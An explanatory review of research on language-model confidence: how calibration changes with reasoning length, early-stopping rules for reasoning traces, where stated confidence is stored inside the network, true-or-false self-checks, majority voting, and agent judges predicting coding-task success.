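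One explanation is that these models' stated confidence is high almost regardless of the question. Across four reasoning models, stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers, and ECE was higher on datasets where accuracy was lower. If a model's stated confidence is always 95%, its ECE falls by one point for every point of accuracy it gains, even though its confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On GPQA, ECE fell by half as much as accuracy rose. If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence must have risen by about 5 points.

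### A second pass over the trace

Mei and colleagues also tested a method they call introspective uncertainty quantification. The model first answers the question and gives its confidence. In a new session, it receives the reasoning trace and the answer, examines the reasoning, and gives a new confidence without changing the answer.

In one example, the model was asked what year Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from Richard Serra. It answered 1961 with 75% confidence, but the correct year is 1969. On the second pass, it found that the reasoning relied on guesses about the artists' biographies and lowered its confidence to 20%.

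The researchers tried three prompts on GPQA, StrategyQA and SimpleQA. A neutral prompt slightly increased the average ECE. A prompt that asked the model to find flaws reduced it, as did a version that also hid the model's first confidence estimate. The effect depended on the model. o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 became better calibrated, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best calibrated at the start, became more overconfident.

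Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not discrimination, so it is unclear whether the second pass finds errors. Asking for flaws may lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike, which would reduce the ECE of an overconfident model. The strictest prompt slightly increased ECE on StrategyQA, where the models were more accurate, which is consistent with a general drop in confidence.

### The claim of a tipping point

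In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) make the stronger claim that more reasoning improves calibration up to an amount that depends on the problem, and that beyond this the model becomes increasingly overconfident. They tested this with 47 questions, each designed to have a tempting wrong answer. One asks how many days a frog needs to reach the top of a 10-meter wall if it climbs 3 meters every day and slips back 2 every night. The correct answer is 8, and the tempting one is 10.

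They set the budget by changing the prompt and tested several budgets on only one model, Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows their results, with mean confidence calculated from the accuracy and the gap.

| Instruction | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Gap | Reported ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0.461 | 0.954 | 0.493 | 0.044 |
| Reason in two or three sentences | 0.732 | 0.981 | 0.249 | 0.104 |
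| Solve step by step | 0.653 | 0.989 | 0.336 | 0.050 |
| Try several approaches and check | 0.739 | 0.984 | 0.245 | 0.015 |

The reported ECE values can't be right, because ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, and each reported value is. With direct answers, for instance, ECE must be at least 0.493, but the reported value is 0.044. The gap also contradicts the claim, since it is largest without reasoning and smallest with the most reasoning. Even the reported ECE values rise and then fall, the reverse of the predicted pattern.

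The sample is also too weak to support a claim about thresholds for individual problems. Only 42% of the responses contained an answer and a confidence that could be scored. Hiremath and Hiremath acknowledge that leaving out the other 58% could make the model look more overconfident than it was, because an uncertain model may be more likely to hedge instead of giving a number.

The paper's mathematical argument assumes that the model picks an answer at the start and never changes it, while its confidence grows as the trace gets longer, so overconfidence grows by assumption. If the answer never changed, accuracy could not rise with the budget, but in the paper's experiment it rose from 46% to 74%. The assumptions also rule out the improvement in calibration that the paper describes before the tipping point, because average overconfidence would grow from the first token. The paper is therefore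 not good evidence that a tipping point exists.

### What could reconcile the results

Task type is part of the explanation, because longer reasoning helps more when a problem can be worked out than when the answer is a fact the model doesn't know. But it can't be the whole explanation, because Podolak and Verma found better discrimination on fact questions, including some from SimpleQA, the dataset on which Mei and colleagues found worse calibration.

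The two scores can also move in opposite directions. Suppose a model gets half its answers right and gives every answer a confidence of 0.7. Its ECE is 0.2 and its AUROC is 0.5. After longer reasoning, it still gets half right but now gives right answers 0.95 and wrong ones 0.85. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its ECE has risen to

0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.45

The longer trace makes the model's confidence much more useful for finding errors but much less accurate as a probability. A correction after training could fix the probabilities.

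The studies also cover different ranges of reasoning length. Podolak and Verma compared no reasoning with some reasoning and saw much of the gain within the first few hundred tokens. Mei and colleagues compared low reasoning effort with high effort, so their models were reasoning in every condition. The first few hundred tokens may help a model recognize doubtful answers, while later tokens mostly repeat conclusions it has already reached.

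This would fit with the importance of exploring alternatives. Inserting "Wait" pushes a model to reconsider its answer, whereas a higher effort setting allows more tokens but doesn't determine how the model uses them. If the extra text only supports the first answer, there is little reason to expect the model's confidence to become more accurate. Yoon's experiment with removed passages supports this explanation, but none of these studies compared traces with and without alternatives while matching their length, at several lengths.

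### Stopping when trial answers agree

If later reasoning often repeats what the model has already decided, a system could save tokens by stopping it. An earlier section described doing this with a probe for correctness. A simpler method asks for trial answers:

1. At the end of each reasoning step, copy the trace so far and add a phrase that makes the model answer immediately.
2. Record this trial answer and discard the copy, so that the original trace doesn't contain it.
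3. Stop when the last k trial answers are the same. Otherwise, continue the original trace.

Suppose the trial answers are 12, 15, 15, 15 and 18, the correct answer is 18, and k is 3.

| Trial | Answer | Matches in a row | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | Continue |
| 2 | 15 | 1 | Continue |
| 3 | 15 | 2 | Continue |
| 4 | 15 | 3 | Stop and return 15 |
| 5 | 18 | – | Not reached |

The rule avoids generating the rest of the trace but returns a wrong answer that the model was about to correct. With k = 4, the model would have reached 18, but a fourth 15 in a row would have caused the same error. A larger k also makes the model stop later on every question where the repeated answer is right.

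Three matching trial answers from the same trace are weaker evidence than three matching answers from separate attempts, because a minus sign dropped early in the trace can affect all three trial answers.

In *CALM*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the accuracy lost by stopping when trial answers first agree, using a 7-billion-parameter distilled model on olympiad problems. Those answers were right 46.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% when the model finished its traces. This loss of 10.4 points is larger than the 3.8 points that Kang and colleagues lost by stopping Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer. The studies used different models and problems, and also different kinds of answer. The model proposes a candidate by itself, while a trial answer may be a guess it makes only because it has to answer.

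Guessing probably explains another large drop in accuracy in the paper. A rule called Answer Convergence, which stops the reasoning when consecutive trial answers match, cut the same model's average trace on GPQA from 7,327 tokens to 348. Accuracy fell from 47.1% to 26.8%, close to the 25% expected from random guessing among four options.

Liu and colleagues' own method, CALM, lets the trace continue but prevents the model from writing "Wait", "Alternatively" or "Hmm" after four matching trial answers, and never before the tenth step. The model can still correct itself and finish on its own, but it is less likely to start another round of checking. In the example above, the model would have gone on to 18.

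### Stopping on a confident answer

A system could also ask the model for its confidence at intervals and stop the reasoning when that confidence is high enough. Suppose the stated confidences for the five trial answers above were 0.50, 0.80, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.92. With a threshold of 0.95, the system would also stop at the fourth trial and return 15. Since reasoning models often state more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, this rule needs a threshold tested on the particular model.

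Hiremath and Hiremath propose CABStop, a different rule based on stated confidence, but they didn't test it. At each checkpoint, the system compares the stated confidence with an estimate of accuracy, such as the share of five new continuations that agree with the trial answer. It stops when the confidence exceeds the estimate by more than a tolerance (they suggest 0.10). The system then returns the trial answer and stated confidence, even though the comparison has just given a reason to doubt both. This could be a bad time to stop, because more reasoning might help when new continuations disagree with the trial answer.

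DEER is a stopping rule that uses token probabilities instead of the model's stated confidence. It prompts the model for a trial answer where the model is about to change direction, for example before "Wait", and ends the reasoning if the average probability of the answer's tokens is above a threshold. A high threshold avoids some mistakes caused by stopping too early, but it may not save any tokens. On GPQA, DEER almost never stopped the three distilled Qwen models that Liu and colleagues tested, and the trial answers increased token use by 0.7% to 2.3%.

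### Detecting that the answer has arrived

Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, trained a detector to recognize when a model has reached the answer it will eventually give. Their method doesn't need trial answers:

1. Sample three traces for each of about 37,000 problems in mathematics, coding and science.
2. Use another reasoning model to find the first place in each trace where the model derives its final answer.
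3. Label every token before that place 0 and every token from there on 1.
4. Train a small network to predict these labels from the model's last-layer hidden states. The network is a copy of the model's last layer with a classifier on top, so it can draw on the whole trace so far.
5. While the model reasons, make a prediction at each token. End the trace when at least six of the last ten predictions give a probability of 0.7 or more that the answer has arrived.

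The detector is trained to recognize the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct, so training doesn't require an answer key. But even a perfect detector would repeat the full trace's wrong answers. In the example with 12, 15, 15, 15 and 18, a perfect detector would stop only at 18, while a real one might stop at 15 because nothing at that point guarantees that the answer will change.

For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the detector reduced the average trace from 5,037 to 2,425 tokens, and accuracy fell only from 91.1% to 90.7%. On AIME 2025, it reduced the average trace by a smaller proportion, from 14,499 to 10,970 tokens, and accuracy fell more, from 74.4% to 69.4%.

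Late answers are one likely reason for the difference. On MATH-500, 93% of the answers appeared in the first 70% of the trace, and for those the detector typically stopped six or seven tokens after the answer. On AIME, 34% of the answers appeared in the last fifth of the trace, and for those the detector typically stopped before the answer. The training data may contribute to this, because it included relatively few long traces. The researchers left out about a quarter of the traces because the labeling model failed to locate the answer in them. Those traces had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for the ones they kept.

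Generating and labeling the training traces took an estimated 1,416 GPU-hours, and each base model needs its own detector. With its detector, Qwen3-8B's average time to answer a MATH-500 question fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds.

### Comparing the rules

The table combines results from Liu and colleagues, averaged over five benchmarks, and Nagle and colleagues, averaged over four. Accuracy changes are in percentage points relative to the full trace. The savings aren't exactly comparable, because Liu and colleagues compared average token counts, while Nagle and colleagues averaged the share saved on each question.

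| Rule | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: tokens saved | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: tokens saved | Qwen3-8B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer Convergence (matching trial answers) | 83% | −28.5 | – | – |
| Dynasor (matching trial answers at fixed intervals) | 33% | −7.2 | 51% | −14.0 |
| DEER (probability of a trial answer) | 19% | −0.1 | 24% | −18.3 |
| CALM (no forced stop) | 25% | +1.1 | – | – |
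| TERMINATOR (learned detector) | – | – | 32% | −1.7 |

Stopping when answers agreed reduced accuracy in both tests. Nagle and colleagues required Dynasor to get eight matching answers in a row, taken every 64 tokens, and it still lost 14 points. Those eight answers cover only about 500 tokens of a trace that may run to 15,000, and a model can easily keep giving the same wrong answer for that long.

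CALM kept accuracy roughly unchanged. Its gain of 1.1 points is weak evidence of an improvement because nearly all of it comes from AIME 2025, where the model got about five more answers right in 90 attempts. TERMINATOR did worse with some models than the table suggests. With Ministral-3-8B, it lost 4.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.2 on GPQA.

The results for DEER are hard to reconcile. On AIME 2025, it left the distilled model's accuracy unchanged at 36.7% but reduced Qwen3-8B's from 74.4% to 21.4%. Qwen3-8B scored 22.0% when told to skip reasoning, so DEER did slightly worse than no reasoning while using over 10,000 tokens per question. DEER's threshold may not transfer between models, but the poor result could also come from a problem in how Nagle and colleagues ran it. In both papers, the researchers ran the competing methods themselves, and no independent test has compared CALM and TERMINATOR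 on the same model.

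## After the answer: how a model judges its own result

Once a model has finished its answer, it can judge the result instead of predicting it. If a user then asks for its confidence, it will state a number. It might work out that number when asked, or it might have already formed an estimate by the time it finished the answer.

### Computed on request or stored in advance

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests two hypotheses about when a model computes its confidence. One is that the model does so only when prompted for it, by looking back at the question and the answer. The other is that it computes its confidence along with the answer, stores it in the hidden states, and retrieves it on request.

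Their main tests used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers, on trivia questions. The prompt contained, in this order:

1. the question and the answer that the model had given earlier
2. a newline
3. instructions to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain", without any reasoning
4. a final colon, after which the model stated its confidence

The hidden state at a token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the hidden state at the newline can't reflect the request for a rating, which comes later. If that hidden state influences the rating, this supports the second hypothesis.

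### Five interventions

The researchers changed the hidden states in several ways and measured how the stated confidence responded. As a control, they usually repeated each change at the token right after the newline.

Steering tests whether a position carries a signal that can raise or lower the model's confidence rating. The researchers took the 25 answers with the highest ratings and the 25 with the lowest, all correct, and subtracted the average hidden state of the low-rated group from that of the high-rated group. Adding this difference at the newline raised the stated confidence on new questions, and subtracting it lowered the confidence. The effect was strongest at layers 21 to 25 for the newline and at layers 30 to 35 for the final colon, where the model states its confidence. Steering at the control token had no effect.

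Patching tests whether the newline holds enough information to produce the rating. The researchers first replaced the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, and the model's confidence fell to the lowest class. Restoring the original hidden state at the newline in layer 25 alone then recovered 24.3% of the lost confidence, compared with −1.4% for the control.

Ablation tests whether the model needs the information at the newline. Replacing that hidden state with an average over 100 other cases partly disrupted the ratings, again most strongly at layer 25.

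To rule out that the newline stores the answer's content rather than confidence in it, the researchers replaced its hidden state with the newline's hidden state from a different question. The rating fell when the replacement came from a low-confidence answer and rose when it came from a high-confidence one. These shifts exceeded the disruption caused by replacements from answers with ratings similar to the original.

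The last intervention, attention blocking, traces the signal's route. Attention lets the computation at one token use the hidden states of earlier tokens, and researchers can switch off the link between any two positions. For this test, they used a shorter prompt to ask the model for a digit from 0 to 9.

| Blocked link | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Final colon reading the question and answer | about 10% | – |
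| Final colon reading the control token | about 10% | – |
| Final colon reading the newline | about 21% | 30–36 |
| Newline reading the answer | about 20% | 22–28 |

Blocking attention from the colon to the question and answer had no more effect than the control, so the model doesn't seem to use them directly when it states its confidence. The signal passes from the answer to the newline and then to the colon.

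The route was less clear with the original prompt. Blocking the colon from attending to the newline had no effect, perhaps because the signal can also travel through the hundred or more tokens of instructions between them. When the researchers stopped all later tokens from attending to the answer's last token, 50% of the ratings changed. When they let only the newline attend to it, 20% changed. The newline therefore carries much of the signal, but other paths contribute.

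### How far the result reaches

These experiments favor stored confidence, but the main ones suppressed reasoning. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. Patching and swapping gave similar results, but ablating the newline had no more effect than ablating the control token. Probes found information about the rating along the reasoning trace, most of all at its last token, so the model can probably retrieve its confidence from the trace when the newline is unavailable. The main results also held in a third model, Qwen 2.5 7B, though steering was weaker.

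The design also leaves some doubt about when the signal forms. The prompt begins by telling the model that it will see an answer it gave before. Kumaran and colleagues argue that the hidden states are the same whether a model writes a text or reads it. That is true if everything before the text is also the same, but the model had first answered under a different prompt. The experiments show that confidence exists before the request for a rating, but they are less direct evidence that it forms whenever a model answers a question.

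The stored signal contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Six summaries of those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, and the hidden state at the newline explained a further 38%. Kumaran and colleagues take this as evidence that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Still, the extra information did not make stated confidence a better guide to correctness than the average token log-probability, which separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.75 against 0.71.

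### Finding errors and fixing them

A follow-up by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, tested whether the stored signal also helps a model find and fix its mistakes. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions, judged each answer right or wrong, and then answered again. It accepted 98% of its right answers but also 68% of its wrong ones. Accuracy rose 3.7 points, from 75.5% to 79.2%, whereas the earlier gain formula predicts a rise of 5.5 points for an independent retry with these error rates.

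Token probabilities did not predict which wrong answers the model would reject (AUROC 0.48). The model's stated confidence did better (0.74), and a probe at the newline did best (the paper gives both 0.892 and 0.958). These figures measure how well each signal predicts the model's verdict, not whether the answer is wrong. A probe that predicted the verdict perfectly would still miss the 68% of errors that the model accepts.

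The researchers argue that a model relying only on token probabilities couldn't detect its own errors. At temperature 0, it always gives its most probable answer, so those probabilities would never favor a different one. But the most probable answer may have a probability of only 0.3, which is a good reason to doubt it. In the researchers' data, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.76) about as well as stated confidence did (0.74).

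It was harder to predict whether a correction would succeed than to predict the model's verdict. The model changed 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected and 27% of those it had accepted, and about a third of these changes produced the right answer. The probe predicted which changes would succeed with an AUROC of 0.614, compared with 0.524 for stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the hidden state encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error, but an AUROC of 0.614 is weak evidence for this.

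The result was stronger for Qwen 2.5 7B (0.774). It was stronger still, at 0.81 to 0.86, when the researchers replaced Gemma's own answer with a wrong one. In that test, however, the model can often "correct" the answer by giving the one it would have given anyway, so the probe may be detecting questions that are easy for the model.

After the researchers corrupted the answer, patching the newline's original hidden state back in recovered about 74% of the model's lost ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. But ablating the newline alone had no effect, because the last token of the answer carries a similar signal. In the middle layers, ablating both did more damage than ablating the last answer token alone.

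### Components that inflate confidence

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of a network that make it confident in wrong answers. For Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, the main subjects were two models with 3 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families. The models answered a question and then stated their confidence from 0 to 99. The search had four steps:

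1. Measure the model's preference for high confidence, as the average score it gives to numbers from 70 to 99 minus the average score for numbers from 0 to 30, just before it states one.
2. Take the answers that the model got wrong and replace each with the right answer.
3. Keep the cases in which this replacement sharply lowers the preference for high confidence.
4. Estimate how much each connection inside the network contributes to the difference between the two versions.

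Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, eliminated 74% to 79% of the preference for high confidence. The most important components were in the middle and late layers, and each model relied on many of the same ones across different sets of questions.

These components raise the model's confidence in whatever answer it chose, largely regardless of whether that answer is true. A control experiment tested this on wrong answers. For example, when asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, one model answered "architect", but he was a politician. Across such cases, substituting the right answer lowered the preference score by 8.50 on average. Substituting another plausible but wrong answer, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.71, and an unrelated phrase, such as "board game", lowered it by 8.68.

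This seems to conflict with the claim that stated confidence reflects an evaluation of the answer. Much of the conflict may come from the selection in step 3, which keeps only cases where the right answer lowers confidence. In cases where the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were entirely different. So Zhao and colleagues found one source of overconfidence, but not everything that determines the stated number. A model could evaluate its answers with moderate accuracy and still be biased toward them.

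Zhao and colleagues weakened the bias by subtracting an "overconfidence" direction from the ten most important components while the model stated its confidence, which improved calibration. On a set of trivia questions, the best setting reduced the Llama model's ECE from 0.570 to 0.020 and the Qwen model's from 0.492 to 0.111. They don't report AUROC, so it is unclear whether the intervention also helps the model separate right answers from wrong ones. Platt scaling, a simple correction fitted to marked answers after training, achieved a lower ECE in all four comparisons, so the intervention is more useful as evidence about the components than as a calibration method.

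### Does confidence affect what the model does?

A model might compute its confidence and state it without using it for anything else. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested this by letting models abstain. They turned hard factual questions into multiple-choice questions with four options. In the first round, the model had to choose an option. In the second, it could also abstain, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, although all of them did. They measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to its first-round choice, rescaled to match accuracy.

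GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its first-round confidence predicted these abstentions much better than question difficulty did. Each extra 0.1 of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 0.77.

However, the model made poor use of this information. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 69.1%, only slightly higher than the 63.7% when it had to answer every question. The same confidence scores had an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal curves of equal width, keeping the 43% of answers with the highest confidence would give an accuracy of about 94%. The decision to abstain is related to confidence, but much of it must depend on something else.

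For the causal test, the researchers steered Gemma 3 27B towards high or low confidence while it chose among the options. Abstention fell from 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Accuracy on the questions it answered fell much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

Kumaran and colleagues built the steering direction in a way that weakens their conclusion. They contrasted cases in which the best option was much more probable than abstaining with cases in which it was only slightly more probable. The direction therefore partly represents readiness to answer, and steering along it would change abstention even if confidence played no separate role. They attribute 67% of the effect to changes in confidence, but their measure of confidence also includes the probability of abstaining. A cleaner test would take the direction from the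 first round, where the model couldn't abstain.

This intervention also acts on a different signal from the one stored after the answer. It changes the last token before the answer, where steering left the stated confidence unchanged in the earlier study. The two signals probably overlap in their influence, since stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities.

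Abstention also depends heavily on the model and the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Gemma mostly did not follow the instruction to abstain below a given confidence until they tried 20 rewordings and picked the one with the highest abstention rate at a threshold of 100%.

### Asking whether the answer is true

A user who wants a check after the answer doesn't need to find the stored signal. One method shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. Kadavath and colleagues called the resulting probability P(True). The model doesn't have to write anything, because its scores for the next token are enough:

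confidence = σ(s_True − s_False)

Here s_True and s_False are the scores for "True" and "False" before the model turns them into probabilities, and σ is the same function that linear probes use. The formula is equivalent to P(True) / (P(True) + P(False)). If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. Since tokens can differ in capital letters or a leading space, the score for each word combines its variants v:

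s_True = log Σᵥ exp(sᵥ)

*When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) compared this true-or-false check with two signals that take less compute, using multiple-choice questions. Both signals score each option using the probabilities of its tokens. One averages the logarithms of those probabilities, and the other adds the logarithms up. In each case, the scores of all the options are then converted into probabilities. The model's answer was the option with the highest average, and the true-or-false check was applied to that answer.

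The table gives the AUROC of each signal. ARC-Challenge contains hard school science questions, while TruthfulQA targets common misconceptions.

| Model | ARC: average | ARC: true or false | ARC: sum | TruthfulQA: average | TruthfulQA: true or false | TruthfulQA: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 0.555 | 0.886 | 0.753 | 0.593 | 0.667 | 0.742 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.765 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.548 | 0.634 |
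| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.759 | 0.693 | 0.590 | 0.608 | 0.659 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.484 | 0.525 | 0.537 | 0.562 | 0.363 | 0.503 |
| R1-Distill 8B | 0.511 | 0.463 | 0.533 | 0.614 | 0.494 | 0.578 |

On science questions, the check worked well for the two Qwen models and Phi-2. On TruthfulQA, TinyLlama's check was worse than guessing, and the sum had a higher AUROC than the check for every model. The sum sometimes chose a different answer, though, so the two signals don't always apply to the same answer.

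The difference matters to a system that answers only when its confidence is high. If Qwen 7B answers only the half of the science questions where its confidence is highest, it gets 12.1% of them wrong using the check and 14.8% using the sum. On TruthfulQA, it gets 35.1% wrong using the check and 25.7% using the sum. The check also needs a second pass through the model, while the sum is available as soon as the model has scored the options.

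Phalod concludes that the check is useful only under certain conditions, which depend on the task, the model, the wording of the prompt and the alternative signals available. For Qwen 1.5B on TruthfulQA, describing the task as an audit in the prompt raised the AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. But rewording the prompt made almost no difference for the Qwen models and Phi-2 on ARC. Even where the ranking improved, the probabilities were sometimes less well calibrated.

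Also, a scoring rule chose an option for the models instead of letting them write their answers. R1-Distill 8B got 27.8% of the science questions right, little better than guessing among four options. It had no chance to reason before either the answer or the check, so its poor result is weak evidence about reasoning models in normal use. For the other models, some of the errors the check found may have been bad choices by the scoring rule.

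### Agreement among samples

The agreement method described earlier measures confidence as the share of responses that give the most common answer. In majority voting, the system also returns that answer. Voting works well when errors are scattered. If 40% of a model's responses give the right answer and the other 60% are spread over many wrong ones, the right answer will usually win.

Majority voting fails when most of the responses contain the same error. If each response independently has a 70% chance of giving the same wrong answer and a 30% chance of being right, the wrong answer wins 84% of the time with 5 responses and 98% of the time with 25. Sampling more responses therefore makes the failure more likely.

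The next table shows how this affects a set of 100 questions if the system takes enough samples for each answer's share to settle at its long-run value.

| Questions | Responses that are right | Most common answer | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 easy questions | 90% | Right | 0.9 |
| 20 with scattered errors | 40% | Right | 0.4 |
| 20 with a shared error | 20% | Wrong, given by the other 80% | 0.8 |

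A single response per question would get 66% right on average, because 60 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.4 + 20 × 0.2 = 66. Voting raises this to 80%. But if the system accepts only answers with agreement of at least 0.7, it rejects 20 right answers and keeps all 20 wrong ones. Accuracy among the accepted answers falls to 60 out of 80, or 75%.

The average agreement is 0.78, close to the accuracy of 0.80, so the confidence may look well calibrated at first. Its ECE is much worse:

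0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.34

Agreement is low for the scattered errors but very high for the shared ones, so no single threshold can remove the shared errors without also rejecting the 20 right answers with low agreement. Checking the content of the answer could still help if the check doesn't depend on the same mistake.

### Why a model can catch some of its own errors

Having a model check its own answer can be useful because checking can be a narrower task than answering. Finding two factors of 2,491 may take many attempts, while checking that 47 × 53 = 2,491 takes one multiplication. In the tax cases described earlier, models that calculated an answer from contradictory facts often noticed the contradiction when they only had to check the facts.

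Once an answer is finished, the model can also evaluate it as a whole. Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. A person may fail to recall the name of a capital city but recognize that a suggested name is wrong. Similarly, a model chooses the first token of an answer before the rest exists, while its hidden state after the answer can draw on all of it. The results on error detection fit this explanation but don't test it directly. Kadavath and colleagues found that models were better at judging an answer when the prompt also showed other answers the models had sampled.

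New evidence can reveal an error that the model couldn't have found by rethinking its answer. A calculator may return a different number, a document may contradict a date, or a coding agent's code may fail a test. The model has to interpret the evidence correctly, but it doesn't need to have known the right answer.

None of this helps much when the answer and the check rest on the same false assumption. If a model has learned that bats are blind, it may write that claim, judge it true, and repeat it in nearly every sample. Phalod's poor results on TruthfulQA fit this explanation, but Phalod presents it only as an interpretation. The two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

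Gemma was also worse at rejecting its own wrong answers than at rejecting plausible wrong answers that the researchers supplied. A simpler explanation than bias toward its own answers, though such bias is possible, is that its own errors came only from questions it got wrong, while the supplied errors also covered questions it could answer correctly. Catching an error that comes from a misconception requires a source without that misconception. A second model may not be enough if it learned the same misconception from similar training data.

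## The same tasks judged before, during and after the work

Most of the scores so far come from experiments on different models and tasks, so comparing them can't show whether a check works better before the work or after it. A few studies keep the tasks fixed and change only when the model makes its estimate. Several of them use agents, systems in which a language model runs commands, edits files or operates other software over many steps.

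### One hundred coding tasks

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, took 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to existing software projects. The average task needs 107 changed lines in about four files. Three models worked on them, and a second agent running the same model estimated the chance of success at several moments:

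- Before the work, the judge had the task description and could read the project's files.
- During the work, it had the solving agent's steps up to the 25%, 50% or 75% mark.
- After the work, it had the task description and the patch (the finished set of code changes), and it could read the changed files.

The judge could not run code at any point, so it made its final estimate by reading the patch, without testing it. The table shows the average estimates.

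| Model | Tasks solved | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

At every point, a calibrated judge's average estimate would match the share of tasks the model solved. The model solved 27% of the tasks, but Claude's average estimate was 17% three-quarters of the way through the work and 61% once the judge saw the patch.

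Confidence fell during the work, but mostly no further on failing attempts than on successful ones, so the drop did little to tell them apart. Kaddour and colleagues report that average confidence in successes and failures stayed within 5 points of each other throughout. They call Claude a partial exception because its drop in confidence correlated weakly with the outcome, but its confidence fell more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38), the opposite of what a useful signal would show. Gemini is a better candidate, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 at the first checkpoint to 0.64 at the other two.

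### Before against after

The next table compares the estimates made before and after the work. It also includes a second version of the final review, in which the judge was prompted to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

| Model | AUROC: before | AUROC: after | AUROC: after, bug search | ECE: before | ECE: after | ECE: after, bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
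| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

All three models ranked the tasks slightly better in their estimates before the work than in the ordinary review afterwards, but the differences are small compared with the uncertainty. GPT's 95% interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and Claude's was 0.49 to 0.78 before and 0.42 to 0.67 after. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the difference has the same direction in all three models, but three coin tosses would also all match one time in four. The experiment gives no sign that reading the patch helped the judges rank the tasks, and only weak evidence that it made their rankings worse.

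The paper also concludes that the later estimates are less well calibrated, but this is true only of GPT. Gemini's ECE improved and Claude's barely changed.

These estimates are all less accurate than simply reporting the model's success rate every time, which would give a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.23 for GPT, 0.17 for Gemini and 0.20 for Claude. The best scores in the study, all from the bug search, are 0.31, 0.51 and 0.26.

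### Why more evidence shouldn't hurt

A judge that uses its evidence perfectly can't do worse on average when it gets more, because it could always ignore the new evidence and repeat its earlier estimate. For the Brier score, the size of the improvement has a simple formula. Let p₁ be the true probability of success given the early evidence, and p₂ the true probability given the same evidence plus something new. Before the new evidence arrives, the expected value of p₂ is p₁, and

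expected Brier with p₁ − expected Brier with p₂ = average of (p₂ − p₁)²

The right-hand side is never negative, so the expected Brier score can't get worse. Suppose the ideal judge starts every task at 0.5 and, after reading the patch, correctly moves half of the tasks to 0.8 and the other half to 0.2. The expected Brier score falls from 0.25 to 0.16, and the difference of 0.09 is the square of the 0.3 change in each probability. AUROC can't get worse on average either, because no other use of the same evidence ranks tasks better than the true probability. The ideal judge's confidence is perfectly calibrated both before and after reading the patch.

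This argument applies only when the later judge has all the evidence the earlier one had. That is true of the estimates before and after the work, but not of those at the 75% mark and the end, because the final judge never saw the solving agent's steps. The argument also holds only on average, so an ideal judge could look worse on 100 tasks by bad luck. If a judge's later estimates stay worse over many tasks, the judge must be misusing the new evidence.

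In one task, for example, the agent had to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the judge gave a 45% chance of success and said the biggest risk was not knowing the exact names that Chromium, the underlying browser engine, uses for the setting. After reading the patch, the judge wrote that the logic seemed sound and gave an 82% chance, but the patch failed. A tidy patch is evidence that the agent understood the task, but it doesn't show that the names are right.

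### Asking the judge to find bugs

The bug-search prompt lowered ECE for all three models but cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary review. The judges gave at least a 70% chance of success to 72% of the failed attempts with the ordinary review and to 45% with the bug search.

In one case, a patch added a new identifier to the list of fields that a library catalog fetches. The ordinary reviewer gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-searching reviewer noticed that a later function would drop the field from the output and gave the patch a 25% chance, and it failed.

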